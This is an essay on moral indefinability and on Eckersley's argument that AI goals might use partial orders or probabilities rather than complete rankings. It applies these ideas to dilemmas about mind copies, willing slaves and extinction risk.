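Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a degree in philosophy, thinks we should stop expecting complete answers. He defends "moral indefinability", the view that no ethical theory both gives acceptable answers to every dilemma and has the virtues we want, such as simplicity and precision. His main reason is that moral intuitions evolved under several conflicting pressures to help small groups cooperate, so we shouldn't expect them to give consistent answers to problems on a vastly larger scale.

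Most people think that killing children is terrible and that choosing not to have any is fine. But if everyone chose not to have children, humanity would die out, and many people think that would be terrible however it happened. Ngo thinks we may have to accept a moral theory that doesn't answer some important questions, stays vague, or changes its principles at an arbitrary point, such as when more than a certain number of lives are at stake.

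Ngo also rejects the hope that an idealised version of each person could supply the missing answers. There are many ways to idealise someone, and they could lead to very different opinions. Even if we agreed on one, the idealised person might think about the question and agree with Ngo.

Ngo is only moderately confident about this, and the history of unsolved dilemmas is weak evidence that no solution exists. Parfit thought that secular ethics was still young. Ngo replies that he sees no principled reason why we would ever complete it, except by raising people who lack the intuitions that stand in the way. He seems right that this would be a bad way to solve a moral problem. But people do sometimes give up an intuition because of an argument, as some philosophers have done with their objection to the repugnant conclusion. We can't tell how far this will go.

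*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) offers a more precise way to leave questions open. Eckersley starts from proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several plausible conditions at once. He concludes that AI systems making important decisions about people shouldn't have goals that rank every outcome. They could instead use a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than, worse than, equal to, or not comparable with another.

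Someone might rank Huemer's World 2 above World 1, World 3 above World 2, and World 1 above World 3. To escape this circle, she has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open. If she leaves only the last one open, the other two still imply that World 3 is better than World 1. Eckersley proves that longer circles also require leaving at least two comparisons open.

She could instead assign a probability to each judgement. In any consistent ranking, at least one of the three judgements must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must have a one-in-three chance or more of being false. For a circle of *n* judgements, Eckersley gives this minimum chance as 1/*n*. If she is 90% sure of each of the first two, she can be at most 20% sure that World 1 is better than World 3, however strongly she feels it. Probabilities give her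 more guidance than a partial order, but like the optimizer's curse, they assume that there is a correct ranking, or at least one she might come to accept.

### When someone has to choose

Eckersley says an AI system whose goals don't rank its options could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or try to find out more. He admits that none is ideal. Asking a human doesn't help much if the human is equally torn. Choosing at random is fairly reasonable when many similar decisions will follow, because no single value will lose every time, but it is a frightening way to make one irreversible decision about all of humanity.

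Treating the options as equally good is also a mistake. Suppose a dying woman can't rank a natural death against becoming an inexact copy. If the two were exactly equal for her, any small improvement to the copy, such as a slightly better memory, should decide the matter, but it probably wouldn't. She does definitely prefer the copy with the better memory to the copy without it, so she should make sure that a series of choices never leaves her with the worse copy when she could have had the better one.

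Doing nothing can have consequences as large as acting. Buchanan could let the southern states organise a government and seize federal forts without deciding that they were entitled to leave. Someone with the power to intervene can leave a moral question undecided, but their choice to act or not will still affect what happens.

Armstrong argues that the stakes in a morally underdefined situation may be enormous. If people could copy their minds into computers, they might escape death and most suffering. But the copies might have subtly different personalities, or lose their memories after a year and have to look up their past in stored videos. They might also produce new beings who share only half of their parents' values. A small default penalty gives little guidance here, because the possible gains and losses are much larger.

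He also asks whether we would accept a 1% higher risk of human extinction to avoid a future with willing slaves or not-quite-human copies. With about eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to some 80 million expected deaths, even ignoring everyone who might have lived later. That seems too many to accept for the sake of avoiding a world that might turn out to be harmless. Yet if everyone had become a copy and the copies had no experiences, the result might be no better than extinction, and the 1% risk would seem worth taking. So the person choosing needs to ask how likely the worst interpretation is and how bad it would be, even if she can't give a precise value to the whole situation.

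Ngo thinks we can often do well enough without answering the fundamental questions, by moving towards outcomes with many good things rather than trying to maximise an exact measure of goodness. This advice is useful when there is a moderate option. For example, a society could let a few dying volunteers become copies before it let healthy people do so, and it could keep the volunteers' original memories in case engineers later learned to restore them. It would learn something about the copies from the volunteers' families, though a copy that behaved exactly like the original might still not be conscious.

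Waiting would also give people time to think, but about 60 million people die every year, and some of them might have lived on as copies. If scanning a brain is easier than deciding what a copy is, people could store scans of those who wanted it and not run them yet. The dead would lose little by the delay if the copies would really be them, and nobody would have created millions of new minds before knowing what they were. Nobody would die while we decided whether to create willing slaves, but there is no similar compromise in that case, because once they existed it would be too late to decide against creating them.
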